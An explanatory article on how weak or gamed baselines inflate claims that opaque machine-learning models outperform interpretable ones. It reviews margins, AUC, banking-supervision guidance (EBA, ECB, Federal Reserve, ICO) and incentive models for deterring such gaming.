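# Weak baselines and comparator gaming in claims that a complex model performs better

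## What a claim of superiority consists of

A claim of superiority states that one predictive model performs better than another at the same task. Machine learning papers that introduce a new method commonly contain one. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 earlier surveys, describes the usual procedure. The researcher trains a model, scores it on data it has not seen, and compares the result with those of earlier methods. If the new score is higher, the method counts as an advance. Some regulators and institutions use the same comparison to apply a performance condition, under which they accept a model that people cannot follow only if it performs better than one they can.

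The developer of the new model usually runs both sides of the comparison. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) says that researchers compare a new method with a few existing ones to establish that the new one is superior. The outcome therefore depends on how well they ran the older methods as well as on the quality of the new one. A weak baseline is a comparison method that scores clearly below what the same kind of method could reach on the same data with reasonable effort. It can make a small or nonexistent advantage look large.

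### Opaque and interpretable models

An opaque model is one whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). A deep neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, is too complicated to follow. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque because it is proprietary.

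An interpretable model is one whose workings people can follow directly, such as a short list of rules, a points score or a small decision tree. Rudin's example is a set of three if-then rules about age and past crimes which, by her account, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does. She holds that interpretability can have no all-purpose definition, because what makes a model usable differs from field to field. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) points out that size also matters, since a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, can become opaque if it has many of them.

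Rudin also disputes the common belief that opaque models are generally more accurate. She writes that complicated and simple methods often show no significant difference on tables of meaningful variables. In her own project on failures of New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, though one project is weak evidence for a general rule. Her objection to the opposing evidence is harder to dismiss. She argues that comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 does not fairly test interpretable models as a class.

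### Baselines

The word baseline can mean a simple method, used to show what is possible without the new idea, or the best earlier method. In *Use Proper Baselines!*, Reiter recommends using the best published result when the task and dataset are standard. If nobody has worked on the task before, he recommends that researchers ideally try a range of standard techniques and tune each carefully. Under a performance condition, the two meanings coincide, because the relevant baseline is the best interpretable model that anyone could reasonably build. Comparator is the broader term for whatever something is compared with, whether another model, a drug, a placebo or a human expert.

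The simplest baseline is a trivial predictor, which ignores the inputs. It gives every case the most common answer or, if the task is to predict a quantity, the average of past values. The University of Florida glossary *Artificial Intelligence Terms and Concepts* uses the average as its example. Such a predictor has no practical use except as a floor for comparison. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives results for a tumour classifier that got 470 of 477 cases right, or 98.5%. A program that always answered "no tumour" would have got 458 right, or 96%, while missing all 19 tumours.

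### Tuning and testing

Most methods have hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training starts, such as the depth of a decision tree or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a neural network. Tuning means trying different values and keeping the best, and the tuning budget is the number of configurations tried or the computing time used. Extensive tuning often brings a new method to its best performance, as Liao and colleagues note, but researchers often tune the baselines less carefully.

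Developers divide their data so that tuning does not distort the final score. They train the model on a training set, compare configurations on a validation set, and measure the chosen one on a test set they have not yet used. The configuration that scores best out of fifty does so partly by luck, so its validation score tends to overstate how well it will do on new cases. The test score becomes inflated in the same way if the developer adjusts the model after seeing it and tests again. Even a test set used only once may resemble the training data more closely than real-world cases do. For medical models, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes internal validation, on data from the same population, from external validation, on people from another place, period or setting.

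### The parts of the claim

Take an invented lender that wants to replace a scorecard, on which applicants gain or lose points for a handful of facts, with a neural network. The sentence "the network predicts defaults better" is incomplete until someone has fixed six things:

- the new model, in its final version and with its hyperparameters;
- the comparator, with its own hyperparameters and its own preparation of the data;
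- the data, including which applicants, from which years, and how the developer divided them;
- the score by which the lender will judge both models;
- the resources allowed to each side, such as tuning budget, input variables and hours of skilled work;
- the margin, which is the smallest difference that counts as better.

Naming the comparator does not fully specify it, because the same method can be run with different settings. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined two papers that each proposed a way of sorting cancer patients into subtypes and compared it with an established method called SNF. One paper ran SNF with 10 iterations and allowed at most 5 clusters of patients, while the other used 30 iterations and allowed up to 15 clusters. When Nießl and colleagues ran both versions on the same datasets,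 the results differed considerably, though neither version was consistently better.

Resources are the hardest part to specify. Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, say that researchers must tune the baselines and their own method "a similar amount", but concede that this is difficult to define. A network may have dozens of hyperparameters and a scorecard only a few, so giving each the same number of trials is not obviously equal effort. The scorecard may gain more from an expert working on its input variables for a week than from a thousand automatic trials.

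### The score

A common score for yes-or-no predictions is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of true cases that a model catches against the share of non-cases it wrongly flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC also equals the proportion of pairs, each made up of one case and one non-case, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. If the model predicts loan defaults, for example, it ranks a pair correctly when it gives the applicant who later defaulted a higher risk than the one who repaid. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. The program that answers "no tumour" every time also scores 0.5, despite its 96% accuracy, because it ties every pair.

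Van Calster and colleagues use the example of a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Their data cover 434 women with malignant tumours and 460 with benign ones, which makes 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. The model's AUC of 0.91 means that it gave the malignant tumour the higher risk in about 182,000 of those pairs. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.89 to 0.93, so even a study of nearly 900 patients leaves an uncertainty of about 0.02 either way.

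The AUC measures only ranking. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would make a woman at extreme risk appear safe, but it would not change the AUC. Partly for this reason, Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUC value is enough by itself to make a model useful.

### The margin

Let *d* be the new model's score minus the comparator's, with higher scores better, and let *M* be the margin, a positive number. Superiority by a margin means that the new model is better by more than *M*:

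*d* > *M*

Non-inferiority means that the new model is not worse than the comparator by more than *M*:

*d* > −*M*

A test set yields only an estimate of *d*. In drug trials, where these ideas come from, regulators account for the uncertainty by looking at the confidence interval. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires the whole 95% interval to lie above −*M* to show non-inferiority, and above zero to show superiority.

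Zero is a low threshold for superiority, and Ganju and Rom (2017), in *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, argue that it leads to contradictions. Their example is a trial of two painkillers, celecoxib and naproxen, which treated celecoxib as non-inferior if it raised the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by less than a third. By the usual reading, celecoxib is non-inferior if its rate is 1.14 times that of naproxen and superior if its rate is 0.88 times that of naproxen, although the two differences are equally large in relative terms. If the makers of naproxen had run a trial with the second result, they could have declared their own drug non-inferior on the same figures. Ganju and Rom would call a treatment clinically superior only if its advantage exceeds the non-inferiority margin.

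The same holds for models. If the lender sets *M* at 0.02 and the network leads by 0.005, the network is better in the bare sense, and the scorecard is non-inferior to it. Whether the network meets a performance condition then depends on which sense of "better" the drafters meant.

Trials rarely set out to show superiority by a margin. Bishara (2024), in *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin*, examined 28 recent sample size calculations and found that only four used the smallest worthwhile difference. One likely reason is that showing superiority by a margin takes more patients. In one of his examples, a trial needs 16 patients per group to show that a treatment has any effect, but 63 per group to show that the effect exceeds half of what the investigators expect.

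### Splitting up a reported gap

The difference that a developer reports is the sum of three quantities:

reported gap = optimism in the new model's score + real gap between the two methods at their best + shortfall of the comparator

Optimism is how far the new model's reported score exceeds the score it would get under proper measurement. The shortfall is how far the comparator's reported score falls below the score it would reach with reasonable tuning. Suppose the lender's developer reports an AUC of 0.84 for the network and 0.79 for the scorecard. The network scores 0.835 when measured properly on fresh data, and the scorecard reaches 0.83 after competent tuning.

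| Part of the gap | Subtraction | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism in the network's score | 0.84 − 0.835 | 0.005 |
| Real gap at their best | 0.835 − 0.83 | 0.005 |
| Shortfall of the scorecard | 0.83 − 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Reported gap | 0.84 − 0.79 | 0.05 |

Of the reported gap of 0.05, 0.04 is the shortfall, 0.005 is optimism, and only 0.005 is real. The reported gap is well above a margin of 0.02, but the real gap is below it. A fresh test set, the standard protection against overstated results, would remove only the optimism and leave a gap of 0.045, so a reviewer who checked nothing else would confirm nearly all of the reported gap. Tuning the scorecard alone would reduce the gap to 0.01.

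The equation always holds because the two middle figures, 0.835 and 0.83, cancel out. The hard part is finding those figures, and a developer's report normally contains neither. Without them, readers can't even tell which model is really better. If the tuned scorecard had reached 0.84, the network would be worse by 0.005, but the reported gap would still be 0.05.

"At their best" means at their best within some budget, and a larger budget may raise either figure. The split also assumes that the developer has already tuned the network well. If the developer picked the baseline's settings on the test set, the baseline's reported score can also be optimistic, which would hide part of its shortfall. The small optimism in the example is plausible for widely used public test sets. Liao and colleagues cite studies of well-known benchmarks, mostly in classification, that found little or no distortion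 after years of reuse, but this is no reassurance about a lender's private dataset.

The split is specific to one dataset and one score. Nießl and colleagues took two pairs of methods, each pair built for the same task, and evaluated each method with the data, competing methods and criteria that the developers of the other method in its pair had chosen. Three of the four methods did worse than under their own developers' design, mainly because the data were different. A developer who picks favourable data can therefore widen the real gap on that data without changing the comparator.

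### Gaming and neglect

Comparator gaming means choosing, configuring or reporting the comparator so that the new model looks better than it is. Neglect has the same effect without the intention. For example, Reiter describes a doctoral student whose algorithm did slightly better than the baseline in one experiment and hugely better in all the others. In the first experiment, the student had used a published result as the baseline. In the others, he had implemented the baselines himself and left them untuned while tuning his own algorithm carefully. Reiter put this down to inexperience, though he suspects that established researchers do similar things.

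Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, gamed a comparison as a demonstration. They invented a prediction method called AINET from which they expected no gain, registered a plan for testing it on simulated data, and found that it performed almost identically to the elastic net, an established form of regression. They then made AINET look superior by altering the simulated data, dropping the elastic net from the comparison and reporting only the favourable conditions. They could offer a respectable reason for each step. For instance, they could justify leaving out the elastic net because the comparison still included a less flexible method, a more flexible one and one of comparable flexibility.

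Leech and colleagues list 44 questionable practices, including three common ways of weakening a rival. Baseline nerfing is tuning the baselines less than one's own model. Baseline hacking is choosing weak baselines to compare against. Runtime nerfing is giving an already trained rival worse settings when it produces its answers, such as a less effective prompt. They class both forms of nerfing as plausibly accidental and baseline hacking as not accidental. This seems too strict about baseline hacking, at least when the rival is an interpretable model. Rudin observes that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable machine learning, and that the usual software offers little support for interpretable models. Someone with that training may pick a weak decision tree because they know of nothing better.

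The figures rarely show whether a baseline was weak by accident or by design. A scorecard's result of 0.79 looks the same whether the developer left the default settings in place out of haste, lacked the skill to improve them, or found better ones and didn't report them. Nießl and colleagues think most such distortion happens without malice, when honest researchers facing an ambiguous choice persuade themselves that the option they hope for is also the right one. A reviewer can ask for a missing competitor, as Pawel and colleagues note, but cannot know that researchers switched to a different score halfway through unless they had registered a plan beforehand. The size of the gap is also a poor guide to intent, since Reiter's student produced huge gaps by oversight alone.

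## Rules that accept an opaque model only if it performs better

The requirement that an opaque model perform better appears mainly in academic proposals and in guidance for banks, and none of the texts described here makes it legally binding. The European Central Bank (ECB) comes closest to enforcing it, because large banks need the ECB's permission to use their own risk models. Other authorities offer recommendations or good practice, and some of the most specific ideas come from researchers.

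The important details of these rules are what the developer must show, which comparator the model must beat and by how much, who builds that comparator, and what happens if the developer cannot show that lead.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin suggested two rules for high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole. She was responding to European data protection law, which she read as requiring only an explanation of an automated decision, not an interpretable model. She objected that it was unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete.

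Under Rudin's first proposal, nobody could deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if there is an interpretable model that performs equally well. She does not say how close two scores must be to count as equal, so the rule, read literally, would allow an opaque model that leads by 0.001.

The comparator is any interpretable model that exists, whoever built it, so the rule is hard to satisfy with a weak baseline. Beating a poor decision tree doesn't show that every interpretable model performs worse, and anyone can refute that claim by producing an equally accurate points score. However, "exists" could mean that somebody has already built the model or that somebody could build it. The first reading lets a developer satisfy the rule in any field where nobody has tried to build an interpretable model, while the second requires the developer to prove that no interpretable model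 could perform as well.

For a few kinds of model, software can prove part of it. Rudin's rule list for predicting rearrest came from CORELS, a program that looks for the list with the smallest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

The number *λ* is the penalty for each extra rule. At *λ* = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Florida, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute, so no other list using the same input variables can score better on those data with the same penalty. A points score might still do equally well, and a list that uses different input variables might do better.

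Older decision-tree algorithms may not find the best small tree. Rudin writes that common ones choose their conditions one at a time, and might use 200 where five would give the same accuracy. When such a tree performs badly, it is difficult to tell whether the algorithm searched poorly or no small tree could do better. A developer who reports the tree's score as the limit of interpretable models assumes that no small tree could do better.

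Under this rule, regulators could hold a seller accountable if an equally accurate interpretable model were found. Rudin suggests that selling an opaque model in that case might count as false advertising. She expects the rule to exclude commercial models that predict rearrest, and possibly credit-scoring models. She concedes that, if applied too broadly, it could discourage companies from work that would benefit society. She suggests compensating developers for lost licence fees by paying them a lump sum for an interpretable model and releasing it to the public.

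Her second, weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. It would not ban opaque models or require them to be more accurate, so readers would judge for themselves whether any gain in accuracy justifies the loss of transparency.

Under these rules, the developer builds the interpretable model that the opaque one must beat. Rudin expects the requirement to make developers try interpretable methods, and the risk of criticism to make them try carefully. That risk depends on critics who can build a better interpretable model and show that it is better. In the earlier lender example, readers could not tell from the scorecard's reported score that it fell short, and an outside critic could not measure the shortfall without the lender's records.

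### The European Banking Authority's recommendation

Banks in the European Union must hold capital against the risk that loans are not repaid. With permission, a bank can calculate much of this requirement using internal ratings-based models, which estimate quantities such as the probability that a borrower will default. In a discussion paper, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts technical standards for the EU's banking rules, considered how far banks could use machine learning in these models.

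The EBA (2021) recommended that banks avoid complexity unless "a significant improvement in the predictive capacities" justifies it. It said banks should leave out input variables that add no significant information, and should not use unstructured data, such as text, if conventional data predict about as well. It also advised against overly complex modelling choices if simpler approaches give similar results.

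The bank must therefore show a significant gain over a simpler approach. The EBA does not say who should build the simpler model or how much work should go into it, so in practice the bank decides both. It also does not define "significant" or "similar".

If "significant" has its statistical meaning, the condition becomes easier to meet as the dataset grows. The ovarian tumour study described earlier had nearly 900 patients, and its AUC had a margin of error of about 0.02 either way. With a similar dataset a hundred times as large, the margin would be about 0.002. A bank with that many borrowers could show that a lead of 0.005 was statistically significant, but that would not show that the lead was large enough to matter.

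It is also unclear which models count as "simpler". The EBA uses the term machine learning for models with many parameters, which need a lot of data and can capture non-linear relationships. It excludes the regressions that most banks use, but admits the line between the two is not clear. A linear regression becomes more complex as the modeller adds terms, such as the square of a borrower's income. A regression with a few well-chosen terms of this kind may be the strongest simple comparator, and a bank that tests only the plainest version would miss it.

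The 2021 paper was preliminary, and the EBA stated that the paper would not bind it. The EBA's follow-up report, *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), repeats the recommendation after a consultation that drew 14 responses, eight of them from associations. The wording softened slightly, from saying that banks "should avoid" the three kinds of complexity to saying that they "are recommended to avoid" them. The EBA attaches no penalty to ignoring the recommendation, although a bank still needs its supervisor's approval for any model that sets its capital.

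The consultation also showed that banks often run the comparison the other way round, with machine learning as the challenger, an alternative model built to test whether the chosen one is justified. Some respondents told the EBA that they build challengers this way or intend to. When the chosen model is a regression, such a challenger can show that the regression is missing something, but not whether a better regression would have closed the gap.

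### The European Central Bank's expectations

The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, which in June 2024 used internal models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposures. In July 2025, it added a section on machine learning to its published guide on how it assesses these models. According to its press release (ECB, 2025), one aim of the section is to ensure that the performance of machine learning models justifies their complexity.

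The test is looser than the press release suggests. In version 4.1 of the guide, the ECB (2026) expects banks to justify the complexity of their models and to avoid unnecessary complexity. Banks should weigh complexity against the increase in performance, but also against how far the model helps them achieve their objectives, make decisions efficiently and manage risk. A bank could therefore try to defend a complex model that predicts no better than a simple one by arguing that it speeds up decisions.

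The ECB does not specify a comparator or the margin by which an opaque model must outperform it. A regression is the obvious choice, because the ECB does not count linear and logistic regressions as machine learning.

Each bank must have its models reviewed by validators who are separate from the staff who developed them. In large and complex banks, the ECB wants the validators in a different unit that reports to a different senior manager. For machine learning models, the validators should assess whether the complexity is justified. They should check how well the results hold up against other approaches, other hyperparameters and the randomness of training. They should also pay particular attention to performance on a separate test set and on data from other periods.

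This is the strongest institutional check in any of the texts, but the ECB does not ask validators to build a simpler model themselves or to tune the one that the developers rejected. It expects banks to document a machine learning component well enough for someone to replicate it, including its hyperparameters, any random seeds and sometimes the order of the training data. The section on machine learning sets no such expectation for the rejected alternative, so a supervisor may be able to rerun the chosen model exactly but have too little information to rerun the rejected one.

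The ECB presents the guide, which is not law, as its understanding of existing rules and states that it should not be read as going beyond them. The main binding text is the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. As the ECB cites it, the regulation requires input variables to form a reasonable and effective basis for the prediction, and estimates to be plausible and intuitive. A bank can meet these requirements without comparing its model with anything else.

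The ECB's guide sets no fixed consequence for unjustified complexity, but the ECB must approve an internal model before a bank first uses it. The ECB also generally expects to treat a switch from a largely traditional model to one based mostly on machine learning as a material change, which needs permission too. If staff overrule the model's ratings too often after approval, the ECB takes this as a strong reason to question the model's design, especially its complexity.

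### A proposed waiver for better models

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, contains a more far-reaching idea about what supervisors should do about models that banks and insurers cannot fully explain. The views in the paper are the authors' own and do not bind supervisors.

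The paper suggests that, as a first step, supervisors could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one. The developer might show how much the complex model improves on challenger models in various scenarios with substantially different inputs. This is more demanding than a single test score, because a model that performs better on last year's applicants may do worse in a recession. But the developer would still supply the challengers, and the paper sets no standard for how good they must be.

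The second step would let firms use complex models that do not fully meet the supervisor's explainability standards if they perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than traditional, simpler ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that banning such models could stop banks and insurers from managing risk well and serving their customers better. They do not define either adverb, and "unambiguously" could mean better on every score, in every scenario, or by more than the statistical uncertainty.

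The comparison matters more under the waiver than under the European texts. The EBA and the ECB expect a bank both to justify a model's complexity and to explain the model. Under the waiver, a large enough performance lead would excuse the bank from part of the explanation. An error in the comparator would then do more harm, because supervisors would have less insight into the model and be less able to notice a problem.

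Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say the waiver should cover only models that fall slightly short on explainability, and that supervisors should consider how risky the use is. Firms might have to monitor the model's outputs, test its stability frequently, improve human oversight and install automatic shutoffs for extreme situations. If they find relevant flaws in a model with a large potential impact, they should be ready to stop using it quickly. For models that determine capital, supervisors could allow only certain types of exposure or set a stricter lower limit on the results.

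Third parties would do some of the stability testing. These tests can show that a model gives consistent answers, but a network can be stable even if it outperforms the simpler model only because that model was badly tuned. None of the safeguards requires a third party to rebuild the simpler model.

Under some rules, better performance does not justify using an opaque model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that under the standards of the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, a model from an outside supplier is not fit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. Such a rule may exclude a useful model, but nobody can satisfy it by weakening a baseline.

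### American and British guidance

American bank regulators do not require opaque models to perform better than transparent ones. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies mention benchmarking against other models as one way to check that a model's design is sound, which may be more practical for some models than evaluating the theory behind them. They do not specify which other models, so a bank could benchmark one opaque model against another.

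The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, but they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Unlike the ECB, they say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on how the bank organises it.

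They also leave out generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because both are new and changing rapidly. Banks must decide for themselves which controls are suitable. Even the suggestion to benchmark therefore does not cover some of the least interpretable systems a bank can buy.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute as guidance for organisations of all kinds. Its chapter on choosing a model, *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, suggests that an organisation replacing an existing system may want to measure that system's performance and interpretability as a baseline for judging whether a more advanced system is worth the trouble.

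An existing system is a convenient comparator but can be a weak one. If a council has used the same points score for ten years, a new network may beat it only because the network learned from more recent data. Refitting the old score to the same data would make the comparison fairer. The ICO notes that careful data preparation and repeated development can make interpretable models more accurate, but it does not require either for the comparison.

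The ICO's firmer advice is that organisations processing social or demographic data should prioritise interpretable models and avoid opaque ones. They should use an opaque model only after considering its risks, and only if additional tools can explain its results well enough for the purpose. These conditions do not require the opaque model to perform better than a simpler one.

The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining AI in practice* is good-practice guidance, not a statutory code. The ICO placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. The ICO has drafted separate guidance on automated decisions, with a consultation open until 29 May 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

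### Whether accuracy and interpretability conflict

A performance condition is useful only if opaque models sometimes predict better. The banking papers assume they do. In 2021 the EBA wrote that greater predictive power comes with more complexity, which makes it harder to understand how a model gets from its inputs to its results. In its recommendation it wrote more cautiously, in both 2021 and 2023, that complexity "may" improve performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to recognise possible trade-offs explicitly.

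Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. She criticises a chart published by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which models become less accurate as they become easier to explain. The chart's axes have no units, and it isn't based on data. She also argues that tests on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of interpretable models, which is that analysts who can follow a model may notice errors in the data, correct them and build a better version. In her project on New York's electrical grid, the most accurate models were small ones built this way.

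In a footnote, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that complex models may not always predict more accurately than interpretable ones. They cite *A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI*, a 2023 report by the Global Risk Institute and Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). The report summarises workshops with people from universities, regulators and the financial industry. It shows that informed people doubt the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

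The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because much depends on the type of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and the ICO likewise expects opaque models to be the most effective for images, speech and video. Rudin expects little difference in performance between opaque and interpretable models when the data are tables of meaningful variables, such as income and payment history. Most credit models fall into this category, since the EBA found that very few of the banks it consulted used unstructured data.

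Banks told the EBA that machine learning could help most where existing models are poor at separating good borrowers from bad ones, particularly if the relationships are non-linear. This is plausible, but the EBA advises caution about the responses because the banks had little experience to draw on.

Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, consider a simple trade-off between accuracy and explainability too crude for finance. The twenty finance professionals they interviewed treated accuracy and legal compliance as prerequisites, and cost and speed as further constraints. The interviews are evidence of what these professionals prioritize, not of which models predict better. They suggest that an interpretable model with a poor score may be rejected before anyone considers its transparency, so tuning the comparator badly can be enough to exclude it.

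The dispute also affects how a reviewer should read a large reported gap. If Rudin is right about tabular data, a network that beats a credit scorecard by 0.05 is a surprise, and the reviewer should check the scorecard first. If the banking papers are right, the same gap may be unremarkable. A reviewer who assumes they are right is less likely to look for a weak baseline.

### What the texts require of the comparator

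Only Rudin's first proposal implies a standard for the comparator's strength.

| Text | Status | Comparator | Lead required | Strength of the comparator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Requirements Regulation, as the ECB cites it | Binding law | None | None | Not applicable |
| ECB guide | Supervisory expectation | None named | Not stated | Not stated |
| EBA | Recommendation | Simpler approaches | "Significant", undefined | Not stated |
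| Federal Reserve | Guidance that the agencies do not enforce | Other models, optional | None | Not stated |
| ICO | Good practice, under review | Existing system, optional | None | Not stated |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, waiver | Proposal | Traditional, simpler models | "Unambiguously and significantly better", undefined | Not stated |
| Rudin, ban | Proposal | Any interpretable model that exists | Any lead | Equal to the best in existence |
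| Rudin, duty to report | Proposal | Interpretable methods run by the developer | None | Not stated |

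## Why such rules reward a weak baseline

A performance condition gives developers a reason to do poor work on the simpler model. Approval depends on how far the opaque model outscores the simpler one, and the developer produces both scores. Time spent improving the opaque model therefore makes approval more likely, while time spent improving the simpler model makes it less likely.

The incentive is probably strongest for companies that sell predictions. Rudin sees no clear way to profit from a model as short as the three-rule list that matches COMPAS, and expects that firms charging for each prediction could lose their profits if customers switched to one. Such firms may also lose nothing from errors, even when a prisoner serves years too long because of a mistake in a risk score. A bank that builds a model for its own lending does lose if the model predicts defaults badly, but it may still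 prefer an opaque model, for instance because lower estimates of risk would reduce the capital it must hold.

### A worked illustration

Suppose, using invented figures, that approval of an opaque model is worth 10 million to its developer, and that the model has a 0.9 chance of passing against a weak baseline and a 0.3 chance against a strong one. The developer's expected gain is 9 million with the weak baseline and 3 million with the strong one, a difference of 6 million. If it takes 100 hours of work to turn the weak baseline into the strong one, each hour costs the developer an average of 60,000 in expected gain, on top of wages.

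Now suppose that the regulator audits approved models with probability *p*, and that an audit always exposes a false pass, meaning a pass that the model would not have earned against the strong baseline. Any model that beats the strong baseline would also beat the weak one. A developer with a weak baseline therefore has a 0.3 chance of a deserved pass and a 0.6 chance of a false one. If the penalty for a false pass is *F*, the average gain from weakening the baseline is

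0.6 × (10 million − *p* × *F*)

The gain disappears when *F* reaches 10 million divided by *p*. At an audit rate of 10%, *F* must reach 100 million, ten times the value of approval. The chances of passing do not affect this threshold, because they determine only how often a false pass occurs.

The calculation assumes that the developer cares only about its average gain, keeps the 10 million even if caught, and saves nothing by neglecting the baseline. Changing the assumptions changes the penalty:

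| Assumption | Penalty needed at a 10% audit rate |
|---|---|
| As above | 100 million |
| A caught developer also loses the 10 million | 90 million |
| Neglecting the baseline saves 0.5 million of work | About 108 million |
| Audits expose half of false passes | 200 million |
| Audits expose one false pass in 20 | 2 billion |

Missed cases matter most, because an auditor who reads the developer's report without rebuilding the baseline may expose very few false passes, and the penalty needed to make up for this may exceed what a firm can pay. If the regulator must also prove intent, it will catch even fewer, since neglect and gaming can produce the same figures. Large penalties also increase the harm that mistaken accusations do to honest developers. If audits rejected one deserved pass in five, an honest developer with an approved model would expect to lose 2 million of its 10 million.

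### Why a stricter statistical test is not enough

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a similar bet. A drug company knows whether its drug works, but the regulator does not. A trial costs $10 million and gives an ineffective drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval brings in $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings in $1 billion, it would gain $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, and an 80% chance of approval for effective drugs, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

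The regulator can deter these companies by limiting what they may earn. Let *C* be the cost of the trial and *L* the profit that the regulator allows after seeing the results. Companies with ineffective drugs have no reason to apply if, for every such drug,

average of *L* ≤ *C*

Bates and colleagues point out that *L*/*C* is then an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the drug does not work. If approval pays 100 times the cost of the trial, an ineffective drug must have at most a 1% chance of approval.

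This protection works poorly for predictive models. Trials are expensive, whereas scoring two finished models on a test set costs little. If the comparison costs 10,000 and approval is worth 10 million, the chance of a false approval must not exceed 0.1%. More basically, Bates and colleagues assume that the applicant takes no hidden action that affects the result, and weakening a baseline is such an action. A stricter test reduces only the risk that the lead is due to luck. In the earlier lender example, the scorecard fell 0.04 short of what it could have reached. With enough test data, the lead this created would pass any significance threshold, because the network really does outperform the scorecard that the developer built.

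A later paper, *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026), relaxes other assumptions by letting the applicant collect evidence gradually and stop at any time. It shows which payment schemes still deter applicants with ineffective products, no matter when they choose to stop. Such schemes would help against a developer who repeats a comparison on new data until the opaque model wins, but not against one who uses the same poor baseline every time.

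*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that licences can attract every AI provider that meets a requirement and deter all others only if no random mixture of failing models counts as a pass. Rules with several conditions often let such a mixture pass. Suppose a model must beat its challengers in various scenarios, as in the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest. One model leads by 5 percentage points of accuracy in a boom and trails by 1 in a recession, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that picks one of them at random for each applicant leads by 2 points in both scenarios and passes, although it has improved neither model.

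*Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (Jagadeesan and Viviano, 2025) comes closer to the problem of a gamed comparator. In its model of scientific publishing, a researcher can secretly bias a result after seeing it, for example by choosing a convenient control group from old medical records. The journal does best by raising the cutoff for guaranteed publication, accepting some results just below it at random, and tolerating a little manipulation. A regulator could similarly demand a larger margin, but an honest developer with a small, real lead would then fail, and a dishonest one could weaken the baseline further. The model also assumes that a larger bias is a greater burden on the researcher. A developer who neglects a baseline saves work, so only the fear of exposure deters it.

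A regulator could instead assume that every baseline is somewhat weak and discount the reported lead. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies evaluators who do this with clinical trials. It finds that researchers' ability to manipulate trials sometimes leaves both researchers and evaluators worse off, so both would gain from strict procedures that prevent it. Honest developers may therefore want an outside check, because without one the regulator would discount their results too.

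### Proving that no rival exists

The regulator could ignore the developer's baseline if the developer proved that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. But failed attempts to build one, however many, would not prove this, because the claim covers every possible interpretable model.

Even simple models are too numerous to check one by one. Rudin describes points scores in which each variable receives a whole number of points from −10 to 10. With 20 variables, there are 21²⁰ such scores, or about 3 × 10²⁶. A computer testing a billion per second would need about nine billion years to test them all. Better algorithms can skip most of them, and Rudin reports that these algorithms find the best score, or nearly the best, within minutes if the number of variables is moderate. As with CORELS, though, the result holds only for one kind of model and one set of variables.

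Hard work doesn't guarantee a strong baseline. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a points score by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the numbers, before an algorithm helped him. A developer who spends months on this may end up with the same score as one who gives up after an afternoon.

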